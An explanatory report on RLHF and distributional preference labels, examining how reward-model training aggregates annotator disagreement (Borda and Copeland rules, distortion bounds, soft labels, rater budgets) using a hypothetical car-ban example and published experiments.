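# Can One Deployed AI Model Act on Distributional Preference Labels?

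## The objection and the training process it concerns

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model that has learned to continue text. Its developers then train it further on human judgments of its replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each judgment is recorded as a preference label, which shows which of two replies to the same prompt a person thought was better. People often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found opposed preferences in over 30% of the examples across two datasets in which several people judged each pair. Before training, developers usually settle such disagreements by keeping only the majority's choice.

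Some researchers would rather keep annotators' disagreement in the training data, recording, for example, that 60 of 100 annotators preferred one reply and 40 preferred the other. An obvious worry is that a company deploys one model to everybody, and that model still has to write one reply. "Fragmentation objection" is this report's own term for the worry, which covers two claims. The output claim is that a model that must give one reply cannot act on a distribution. The training claim is that labels that record a split weaken the signal the model learns from. The two claims concern different stages of training, and either could be true without the other.

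### From two replies to an assistant

Suppose a user asks whether the city should ban cars from its center. Reply A argues for a ban, reply B sets out both sides, and reply C argues against a ban. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses a similar question as an illustration, but the replies and rankings here are hypothetical. A hundred annotators rank the three replies from best to worst. Sixty of them favor the ban and prefer a balanced account to the case against it, so they rank the replies A, B, C. The other forty like the balanced reply best and the case for a ban least, so they rank them B, C, A.

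Developers often break such rankings into pairs, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pairs remain popular because they are simple and fit naturally into probabilistic models of choice. Three replies make three pairs:

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Majority label |
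|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60 | 40 | A |
| A or C | 60 | 40 | A |
| B or C | 100 | 0 | B |

The annotators' judgments are then merged. Zhang and colleagues call majority voting the standard method, and Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public preference datasets contain either one annotator's judgment per item or one merged label. When only the right-hand column is kept, the contested pairs look exactly like the unanimous one, and the data contain no record of forty people's objection to A.

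Next, developers fit a reward model: a model, usually itself built on a language model, that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number as the reply's score. The standard formula for this step is the Bradley–Terry model. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of about 0.41 gives 60%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probability. For each label, the penalty (the "loss") is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. Training adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty as small as it can.

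In the last stage the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant toward replies with high scores, with a second penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal end point of this process. The trained assistant produces a reply $y$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

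where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing that reply and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes.

Suppose the reward model has captured the 60/40 split between A and B perfectly, as a gap of 0.41, and the starting model was equally likely to write either. Under this formula, with $\beta = 1$, the trained assistant writes A one and a half times as often as B, which happens to match the annotators. With $\beta = 10$, it writes A about 58 times as often. The last stage can therefore turn an accurately recorded mild majority into near unanimity. Halpern and colleagues likewise point out that mistakes that look minor in the reward model's scores can grow large in the assistant.

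Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula above so that the assistant's own probabilities, relative to those of the starting model, serve as the scores, and it fits those probabilities directly to the comparisons. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, credit DPO with greater efficiency because it avoids the repeated cycle of writing and scoring. But DPO uses the same labels, so it is still affected by how disagreement in them was handled beforehand.

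### Labels that keep the split

A distributional label records the share of annotators behind each answer. For the first pair in the table it reads "60% A, 40% B" where the merged label reads "A". A soft label is a distributional label that serves directly as the training target, so the reward model aims at 0.6 for that pair and not at 1. The penalty for the pair becomes

$$-0.6 \log P(A \succ B) - 0.4 \log P(B \succ A)$$

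and for this pair taken alone it is smallest when the gap between the scores is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A hard target of 1 has no such resting place. Every widening of the gap lowers the penalty a little further, and only the pull of other examples or the end of training stops it. *ResponseRank* (2025), a work on learning how strong a preference is, includes a concrete case among its comparisons: a Bradley–Terry model with annotators' agreement scores as its targets.

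A cruder method achieves the same effect by skipping the merging and using each annotator's judgment as a separate training example. Sixty copies of the pair labeled A and forty labeled B give a total penalty exactly a hundred times the soft-label penalty. Soft labels therefore need no special training method, at least at this stage.

The case for keeping such labels, known as perspectivism, predates chat assistants and developed around classification tasks like hate-speech detection and medical diagnosis. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, describe a radiology study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 images. No expert agreed with the majority's diagnosis in more than 89% of cases, so the merged answer key represented none of them well.

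Cabitza and colleagues distinguish two strengths of perspectivism. In the weak version, researchers collect many labels for each item and then choose one, usually by some kind of vote. In the strong version, they keep all the labels through training and evaluation. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) draw a similar line in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, where weak perspectivism stops at collecting and analyzing individual labels and strong perspectivism uses them to train or test models. The distinction is not always clear in practice. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the same argument, describes copying each item once per label as the easiest strong method but lists it as weak in its table of methods. For the fragmentation objection, the useful test is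 whether training uses the label shares at all, and training on these copies does use them.

### The claim about training

Both halves of the objection have an early source in a distinction that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues drew in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, while in prescriptive annotation they apply a belief already written in guidelines. Röttger and colleagues argue that descriptive labels are hard to use for training a model to behave in one pre-specified way, and that a dataset built with neither paradigm in mind has no clear use.

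They ran a small experiment to show the contrast. Sixty annotators, in three groups of twenty, marked the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.20 in the group asked for personal feelings, 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the instructions, and any distribution of labels partly reflects what the annotators were trying to do. Detailed guidelines suit a social media company with a content policy to enforce. They help less with the car ban, because somebody would first have to write down which of the three replies is right, and the annotators disagree about that.

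Luo and colleagues put the training claim in its most general form. Ambiguous or conflicting feedback, they write, can obscure the true reward, and datasets with high consensus make for robust reward models. They back this with a theorem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the squared error in the learned scores, and let "regret" be the true reward lost by always picking the reply that the learned scores rank first. Then

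$$\text{regret} \le c\,\varepsilon^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how clearly people prefer the best reply across prompts. When preferences are as clear as possible, the bound shrinks in step with $\varepsilon$. When nothing guarantees any clarity, it shrinks only with the cube root. For an error of 0.001 that is the difference between 0.001 and 0.1, leaving the constants aside.

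This supports the idea that contested questions are harder to learn from, but it does not establish the training claim. The quantity $\alpha$ describes how divided people are, and they are equally divided whether the label is stored as "60/40" or as "A". The theorem also assumes there is a single true reward against which to measure regret. A majority vote over the car-ban labels produces a cleaner signal, which is an advantage if the target is the majority's view, but that signal is wrong if the target is the state of opinion.

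Dataset builders act as though the claim were true. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a preference dataset from the chip company Nvidia, the team collected up to five annotations per item and kept the three that agreed most closely. All its filtering together removed about half of the annotations, though the team recognized that some differences could come from subjectivity rather than misunderstanding. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), drops an item if even the three closest annotators differ by more than two points in the strength of their preference, on the grounds that the task was probably too subjective or that annotators had missed something. Items whose remaining judgments cancel out to a tie stay in the public release but are not used in reward-model training. These filters are good evidence of what practitioners expect to work, but weaker evidence that it does work, since they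 remove careless labels and honest disagreement together.

Cost is another source of dilution. Cabitza and colleagues list the need for several raters first among perspectivism's drawbacks, ahead of its poor fit with standard methods and the difficulty of checking a model when no single right answer exists. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative distribution for one item takes dozens of annotators, perhaps hundreds, and cite a study that gathered toxicity ratings from 641 people but for only 15 examples. Preference datasets have far fewer annotators per item, so many of their distributions are only rough estimates. With five annotators, a "60/40" label is three people against two, and an evenly split population would produce a three-to-two result, in one direction or the other, in 62.5% of samples.

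### The claim about output

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) make the output claim in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*. They observe that even when researchers model a diversity of opinions, the resulting model typically produces a single output, and that the field can measure the quality of that output only by its closeness to the merged label. They sympathize with perspectivism, so this is more a complaint about unfinished work than a case for giving up. They also argue that one output can often serve people who disagree. If one annotator wants a reply free of discrimination and another wants a short one, a short reply free of discrimination will please both. The car ban is a harder case, because no reply can both endorse the ban and reject it.

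Cabitza and colleagues also decline, "for now", to dispute the premise that a system built to support decisions should propose one best label. Weak perspectivism is coherent for anyone who accepts that premise, because it consults widely and then chooses one label. Wu and Bodhwani likewise grant that merging can be useful when a system must choose an action. Xu and colleagues give the example of a court, which must issue one binding ruling even when its judges are split.

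But the court also publishes the dissents, so the comparison begins to count against the objection. A hate-speech classifier has two possible outputs, and either one leaves out some annotators' views entirely. An assistant answering the question about cars writes prose, so it can give reply B. Both systems produce one output, but that limit constrains the classifier far more. The assistant is similarly constrained mainly when it must either do something or not, such as when it decides whether to refuse a request.

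So there are several things a single model might do with the knowledge that opinion on the ban splits 60 to 40:

- It could choose by a fixed rule, such as always giving the majority's favorite, or by lot, giving A to 60% of the people who ask and B to the rest.
- It could hedge, with a guarded answer or a question about what the user wants to know.
- It could present several views in one reply, as B does.
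- It could be steerable, and argue the shopkeeper's or the cyclist's case when a user asks for it.
- It could personalize, and fit the reply to what it knows or infers about the user.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) formally defines three of these. It calls presenting all the reasonable views Overton pluralism, following a requested perspective steerable pluralism, and answering in a population's own proportions distributional pluralism. Steering and personalization both depend on who is asking and what they want, which the 60/40 label does not contain. For a user who types only the question, the developer still has to choose a default reply.

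## How single-answer training already settles disagreement

A common reply to the fragmentation objection is that single-answer training involves the same choice, and developers make it without noticing. When they keep one label per pair, or fit one score per reply, they also decide whose view the assistant acts on when people disagree. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators genuinely disagree, fitting a reward model combines their preferences as well as estimating them, and the rule for combining them is implicit in the training objective. In the simplest setting, a theorem identifies that rule exactly.

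### Bradley–Terry training as a vote count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is the obvious case. Without it, the reward model must give a single score to a reply that some people love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. To get a reply's Borda count, take the share of annotators who prefer it to each rival and add up the shares. For the car ban:

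| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (for the ban) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B (balanced) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C (against the ban) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The fitted reward model therefore gives B the highest score, although a majority of annotators prefer A to B and a majority prefer A to C.

This happens because of what training has to match. When the total penalty is as small as possible, the scores satisfy one equation for each reply $i$:

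$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the share of annotators who prefer reply $i$ to reply $j$. The right side is the Borda count, and the left side is the reward model's prediction of that total. Only the totals have to match, so the predictions for individual pairs can be wrong. Solving the three equations for the car ban gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. These scores predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, but the true figure is 40%. One score per reply cannot fit all three pairs. The last stage of training then enlarges the error. With $\beta = 10$ and a starting model equally likely to write any of the three replies, the assistant writes B about 21 times as often as A.

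Suppose the developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. Every 0.6 becomes a 1 and every 0.4 becomes a 0, so the counts are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and A comes first. Halpern and colleagues point out that merging labels this way turns Bradley–Terry training into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Two companies could therefore use the same hundred annotators, replies and penalty, yet release one assistant that argues for the ban and another that sets out both sides, only because one company took a majority vote first, a step that looks like data cleaning.

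The theorem also weakens the output claim. Soft labels are equivalent to pooled comparisons, so a reward model trained on them has a single target, the Borda ranking, though that may not be a good target.

### What the count rewards

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a smaller example of the same case. Three of five people rank blue over red over green, and the other two rank red over green over blue. Under Borda, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, which the paper calls counterintuitive. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda more favorably, as a rule that rewards broadly acceptable replies and marks down polarizing ones. The classic complaint is that it favors the bland over the distinctive. This fits the car ban well, since everybody ranks B first or second, while forty people rank A last. A developer could reasonably defend either reply.

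The result's dependence on C is harder to defend. Nobody ranks C first, yet B leads only because all hundred annotators prefer B to C, while only sixty prefer A to C. Halpern and colleagues' more general version of the theorem weights each rival by how often it appears among the candidate replies. For the car ban, B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the candidates, and A wins if C's share is below that. Four paraphrases of A alongside one copy each of B and C would put A first, assuming that annotators don't care which paraphrase they get. So the assistant's stance on the ban can depend on how often the starting model happened to write an argument against it. Halpern and colleagues report that a reweighted penalty can correct for near-duplicates, but somebody then has to define when two replies count as close.

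Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the sixty supporters of the ban pretend to like the balanced reply least, the counts become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and they get the reply they wanted. They would not need to pretend under a majority vote on each pair.

It is less certain how closely real training follows the theorem. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give any reply any score. In a small simulation, the learned scores followed Borda closely. Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of it by the opposite standard, so that a reward model could not infer the standard from the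 prompt. Then they tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for one trained on both. The experiment doesn't test the Borda formula itself, but it does show that pooling the two kinds of labels in a language model produced an intermediate rate that nobody had chosen.

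However, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF does respect majorities under mild assumptions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the key assumption as a single evaluator for each comparison, which matches many public datasets. With one label per pair, every share is 0 or 1, so a reply's Borda count is its number of wins.

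But in that case the "majority" on each pair is one person. If a randomly chosen annotator judged each car-ban pair, A would have a 36% chance of winning both its comparisons, and B would have a 40% chance of winning both of its own. In the remaining 24%, the labels would form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The result would therefore depend on which annotators were sampled. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts probably evens out some of this luck, but it does so by pooling the judgments again.

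### Distortion: how much satisfaction training can lose

Borda and majority rule can disagree, and preference labels can't fully settle which serves people better because they don't record how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations. In one, half the people gain 3 points of satisfaction from switching to a new reply and the other half lose 1, so average satisfaction rises by 1 point. In the other, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so the average falls by 1 point. Both populations produce the same 50/50 label.

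Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much this missing information can cost. They define a training method's distortion as

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average satisfaction}}{\text{average satisfaction after training}}$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case users get half the satisfaction they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user's satisfaction with a reply lies between 0 and 1, and that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry formula, making more mistakes when two replies are close in satisfaction. How reliably people choose is set by $\eta$. (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, but the training formula above already uses $\beta$ for how hard training pushes.) They analyze one prompt at a time, with unlimited comparisons, so the bounds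 don't include errors from applying preferences from one prompt to another.

The bounds depend on the quantity

$$D = \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

If a user has a 1% chance of picking the worst possible reply over the best one, $\eta$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is about 2.34.

| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least $D$ when there are many possible replies | at least $D$ |
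| Nash learning | $D$ (2.34) | $D$ (2.34) |
| RLHF and DPO | at most $D^2$ (about 5.5), and always worse than $D$ with three or more replies | can grow exponentially with $\eta$, or without any bound for some ways of choosing pairs |

The proof of the lower limit uses an example in which 1% of users get full satisfaction from one special reply and none from any other. The other 99% get nothing from the special reply and a tiny amount, 0.0043, from each of the rest. With $\eta$ at 4.6, every pair of replies splits 50/50, so no method can pick out the special reply except by luck, although it gives 2.34 times as much average satisfaction as the others. The loss arises because a person can't choose a reply more than 100% of the time, so the labels hardly reflect that the minority cares more than two hundred times as much.

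Nash learning, the method that reaches the lower limit, trains the assistant without scoring replies. It trains toward a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. When one reply beats every rival by majority, as A does in the car ban example, the mix contains only that reply.

RLHF can do much worse when training limits how far the model can drift from its starting point. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most of the training comparisons involve a third reply that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the one between the other two replies, and the assistant ends up preferring the worse of the two replies it can actually give. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared replies are typical of what the starting model writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF can then come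 close to the best possible average satisfaction, and that when the replies aren't typical, the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The exponential bound therefore describes what can happen with badly matched data more than how RLHF normally performs.

Majority labels pose the most awkward problem for the fragmentation objection. Whenever one reply beats every rival by majority, majority merging and Nash learning choose the same reply, so without a limit on drift they share a guarantee of 2.34. The proven guarantee for soft labels in a Bradley–Terry model is weaker, at about 5.5. On this measure, discarding the split can give better protection than keeping it and fitting it in the ordinary way.

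A model that satisfies its users on average can still fail a minority of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback removes information that a minority badly needs. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) looks for guarantees that hold for groups as well as for the whole population. It notes that training a separate mix of replies for every combination of $K$ overlapping groups could mean $2^K$ learning problems, with the data split among them. Ten groups would mean 1,024 problems, so the worry about a diluted signal is justified for this approach at least.

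### What the argument establishes

No default method of combining labels is neutral. A developer who merges labels by majority has adopted the Copeland rule, and one who pools them has adopted something close to Borda. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a few people usually make the choices throughout AI development, from whether to build a system at all to which training objective to use. Many others have a stake in these choices, but their preferences enter implicitly or not at all.

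Evidence from labeling also counts against treating the majority's answer as the truth and disagreement as noise. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators had marked each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and had highlighted the words that led them to their answer. On posts where annotators split between hate speech and offensive, 73.1% of the pairs who gave different answers had highlighted substantially the same words. These pairs seem to have reacted to the same content but set different thresholds for hate speech, so a majority vote picks one threshold over another.

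However, none of this shows that keeping the split makes a model behave better. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one classifier on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate output for each annotator. Their accuracy on disputed posts was 57.9%, 57.7% and 54.5%, respectively. The second and third were less confident when they made mistakes at the boundary between hate speech and offensive speech, with average confidence of 0.65 and 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the first. Accuracy is a slightly unfair test here because it assumes one right answer for posts whose answer is disputed, but the results still give no sign that soft labels alone fix anything.

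The clearest benefit of the split is that a developer who stores the shares can change the rule without paying for new annotations. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer can compute Borda counts, pairwise majorities and Copeland scores from the same table of shares. The majority labels alone are not enough to compute Borda counts.

But pairwise shares lose information too. In one city, half the annotators might rank the car-ban replies A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so B, the balanced reply, is everybody's second choice. In another city, half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, so B is the favorite of one half and the least favorite of the other. Every pair splits 50/50 in both cities. A developer who wants to know whether B is a compromise or divides people needs the full rankings, or at least several linked judgments from each person.

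### The case for a simple, published rule

A critic who accepts all this might still object to distributional labels, arguing that if somebody has to choose, the choice should be simple and public, such as majority rule or a written guideline on how the assistant handles contested political questions. Users can read such a rule and argue with it, but hardly anyone could work out that an assistant supports a car ban because arguments against it made up less than a fifth of the candidate replies. This seems right as a criticism of pooling labels and accepting whatever comes out.

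But neither of the critic's rules is as simple as it looks. Majority rule produces no winner when majorities prefer one reply to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, so the published rule needs a second part to break the deadlock. Halpern and colleagues observe that a written guideline shifts the disagreement to the principles, because people must agree on them and then decide what happens when they conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes cases where all the principles favor the same reply, cases where they conflict, and cases where they give no guidance. Annotators can set aside their own judgment only in the first. On the car ban, a principle of answering directly would favor A and a principle of even-handedness would favor B, so a guideline that says "Be direct and even-handed" leaves the choice to whoever applies it.

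Training can also depart from a guideline that everybody accepts. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each written principle as a voter that compares replies. A reward model trained on two principles, helpfulness and low toxicity, may fail to score reply A above reply B even when A is both more helpful and less toxic. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed this for the simplest reward models, which take a weighted sum of fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer and a fixed width. In one of their constructions, three voters agree on only one pair of replies, and training reverses the ranking of that pair.

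The Borda theorem rules this out for a reward model that can score every reply independently. A real reward model scores all replies with the same parameters, so fitting the common or heavily weighted comparisons can make it misrank a rare pair of replies on which all the principles agree. The proofs use specially built cases and don't cover networks the size of a language model, so they show that this failure can happen but not that it is frequent. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that, under idealized conditions, spreading the comparisons evenly can prevent the failure for the simplest reward models.

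A published rule needs checking against what the trained model does, and the annotators' split helps with that check. For instance, it shows whether "the majority decides" meant 60 people out of 100 or 99. A developer can publish the rule and keep the split, and can then be held to the rule. The critic's point is strongest where a guideline already determines the reply. In those cases, collecting dozens of judgments on each item adds little beyond a record of who would have disagreed.

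## What distributional labels do to the training signal

Developers who keep the annotators' split still have to train on it, and the training claim is that a split label teaches a model less than a single answer does. The slope of the soft-label penalty shows how much less, at least for one pair of replies. With $\Delta$ for the gap between the two scores, $\sigma(\Delta)$ for the Bradley–Terry probability of the first reply and $p$ for the share of annotators who prefer it, the penalty and its slope are

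$$L(\Delta) = -\left[p \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\right], \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - p$$

Each training step moves the gap against the slope, and the slope is just the predicted share minus the recorded share. Training comes to rest when the two are equal, at $\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Until then, the strength of the push depends on how far the prediction is from the label:

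| Predicted share for A | Push from the hard label "A" | Push from the soft label "60% A" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 toward A | 0.10 toward A |
| 60% | 0.40 toward A | none |
| 95% | 0.05 toward A | 0.35 toward B |

A new reward model starts near the first row, where a 60/40 label pushes its prediction one fifth as strongly as a hard label does, and a 50/50 label doesn't push it at all. This is the dilution described in the objection. But in the last row, the reward model greatly overestimates how likely people are to prefer A, and the 60/40 label pushes its prediction down seven times as strongly as the hard label pushes it up.

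The first training update on a contested pair is meant to be small. If 60 out of 100 people prefer one response, the reward model should move only a little toward it. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues more generally that when annotators disagree systematically, the distribution of their votes estimates the truth about the item far better than any one vote. On this view, the known benefits of soft labels, such as less overfitting and more accurate confidence, come from training on the correct target.

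The weak push is a drawback when the split doesn't reflect what people want. Suppose everyone would prefer the correct one of two replies, but one annotator in five misses the mistake in the other. The label is then 80/20, the first push is 60% as strong as it should be, and training stops at a gap of 1.39. The reward model still ranks the replies correctly, but its target for this pair is the same as for a pair on which a fifth of people sincerely disagree. A majority vote would usually have removed the oversight.

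### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues examined this in two datasets built mostly from real requests to chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotators each, and the annotators had opposed preferences on 39% of the pairs. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, and they had opposed preferences on 24%. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

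| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes or broken output in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the assistant says it can do | 4% | 4% |

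These percentages are rough, since three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same examples (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58), but their approximate size still bears on the objection. Mistakes in a reply that some annotators catch and others miss play a part in about a seventh of the disputes in one dataset and a quarter in the other. For those pairs, keeping the split probably does weaken the training signal. In most of the others, the annotators disagreed because they wanted different things, not because any of them was wrong.

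The table also shows how unusual the car ban is. A typical dispute in these datasets is over whether 350 words is too long for an answer to a question about a necklace. A 60/40 split gives the reward model the same training signal whether the dispute is over length or politics, although a developer might want to handle the two cases very differently.

### A few raters or many items

Even when the disagreement is real, a handful of raters measures it badly. If a share $p$ of the population prefers a reply and $m$ people judge it, the recorded share has a standard error of

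$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

With five raters and a true share of 60%, the label's standard error is 0.22, so a label of 40% or 80% would not be unusual. Majority voting is also unreliable with five raters, because the minority side wins about 32% of the time. With 25 raters, the standard error falls to 0.10 and the chance of a wrong majority to 15%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 96 raters.

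This looks like a strong argument against distributional labels, since nobody will pay 96 people to judge each of 10,000 pairs. But it assumes that every item must carry its own accurate share. Suppose a developer can afford $B$ judgments and gives each pair $m$ raters, which leaves $B/m$ pairs. A reward model learns general tendencies, such as a liking for short replies, by averaging over many pairs, and the variance of such an average is

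$$\frac{m}{B}\left(V_{\text{pairs}} + \frac{V_{\text{raters}}}{m}\right) = \frac{m\,V_{\text{pairs}} + V_{\text{raters}}}{B}$$

Here $V_{\text{pairs}}$ measures how much the true shares differ from pair to pair, and $V_{\text{raters}}$ measures how much single judgments scatter around each pair's share. With a fixed budget, each additional rater per pair increases the variance, because another judgment on the same pair reduces only the error from scatter among raters, while a judgment on a new pair also reduces the error from differences between pairs.

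If new pairs cost little, the best plan for training is to collect one judgment each on as many pairs as possible. A reward model trained on single judgments of thousands of similar pairs can still learn that people split 60/40 on pairs of that kind, even though no individual label records a split. But the developer needs a test set with several raters per item to check whether the predicted shares are right for particular items.

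A developer who already has several annotators' votes on each item can train on the vote shares as soft labels, or can draw one annotator's vote for each item at the start of every pass through the data. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that the expected penalty is the same for both methods. On a set of labeled images, the two performed equally well when the full distribution of votes was available, but drawn votes did better when each image had only a few votes. The advantage was larger where those few votes gave a misleading share. The experiments involved naming objects in pictures, so they support the same conclusions for preference labels only by analogy.

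A closer test comes from work on autoraters, which are language models that judge other models' replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to state the probability that a person would prefer one reply to another. They spent the same budget of 50,000 labels in two ways. In the first, they collected ten labels for each of 5,000 pairs and taught the model to reproduce the observed share. In the second, they collected one label for each of 50,000 pairs and used reinforcement learning, with a reward of

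$$1 - (q - y)^2$$

where $q$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 or 0 depending on the label. If 60% of people prefer the reply, the average reward is highest at $q = 0.6$, so the model learns to report shares although it never sees one.

Models trained on the wide, thin dataset predicted ten-vote shares on new pairs more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.076 for Gemma and 0.089 for Qwen, compared with 0.097 and 0.114 for the narrow dataset. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of prompts, which fits the formula above, but their experiment can't confirm it because the training method changed along with the data. With a different reward on the same 50,000 labels, Qwen's error was 0.119, slightly worse than with the narrow dataset. The labels also came from Google's Gemini model playing randomly chosen personas, whose disagreements may be tidier than people's.

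The best result is still not very accurate. Its mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, and sampling error in the ten-vote shares can explain at most a third of the squared error. But learning to report shares doesn't seem to have ruined the models' judgment where one answer is right. On a test of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the trained Gemma scored 46.6%, compared with 44.6% for the much larger Gemini-1.5-pro. The comparison has no score for Gemma before training, so a smaller loss is possible.

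### Reward models trained on every judgment

Zhang and colleagues tested the training claim on human preference labels. They trained some reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the majority's choices and others on every annotator's judgment as a separate example, which amounts to training on soft labels. They then measured how often each model agreed with individual annotators on 500 new pairs. No model can score near 100% on this measure, because the annotators contradict each other.

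On MultiPref, accuracy was 0.663 with merged labels and 0.648 with all the individual labels. On HelpSteer2, it was 0.683 and 0.678. Both differences are in the direction that supports the objection, but differences this small on 500 pairs could easily be chance. A second type of reward model, which predicts each reply's rating on a five-point scale, was slightly more accurate on HelpSteer2 with all the individual labels (0.675) than with merged labels (0.669).

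The reward model's confidence changed more. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on merged labels gave its preferred reply an average probability of 0.79. Training on all the judgments reduced this to 0.67, even though the labels for these pairs should have raised it. The most likely explanation is that the same parameters score every pair, so the weaker targets for disputed pairs also lowered the probabilities for undisputed ones. On HelpSteer2, the drop was only from 0.75 to 0.72.

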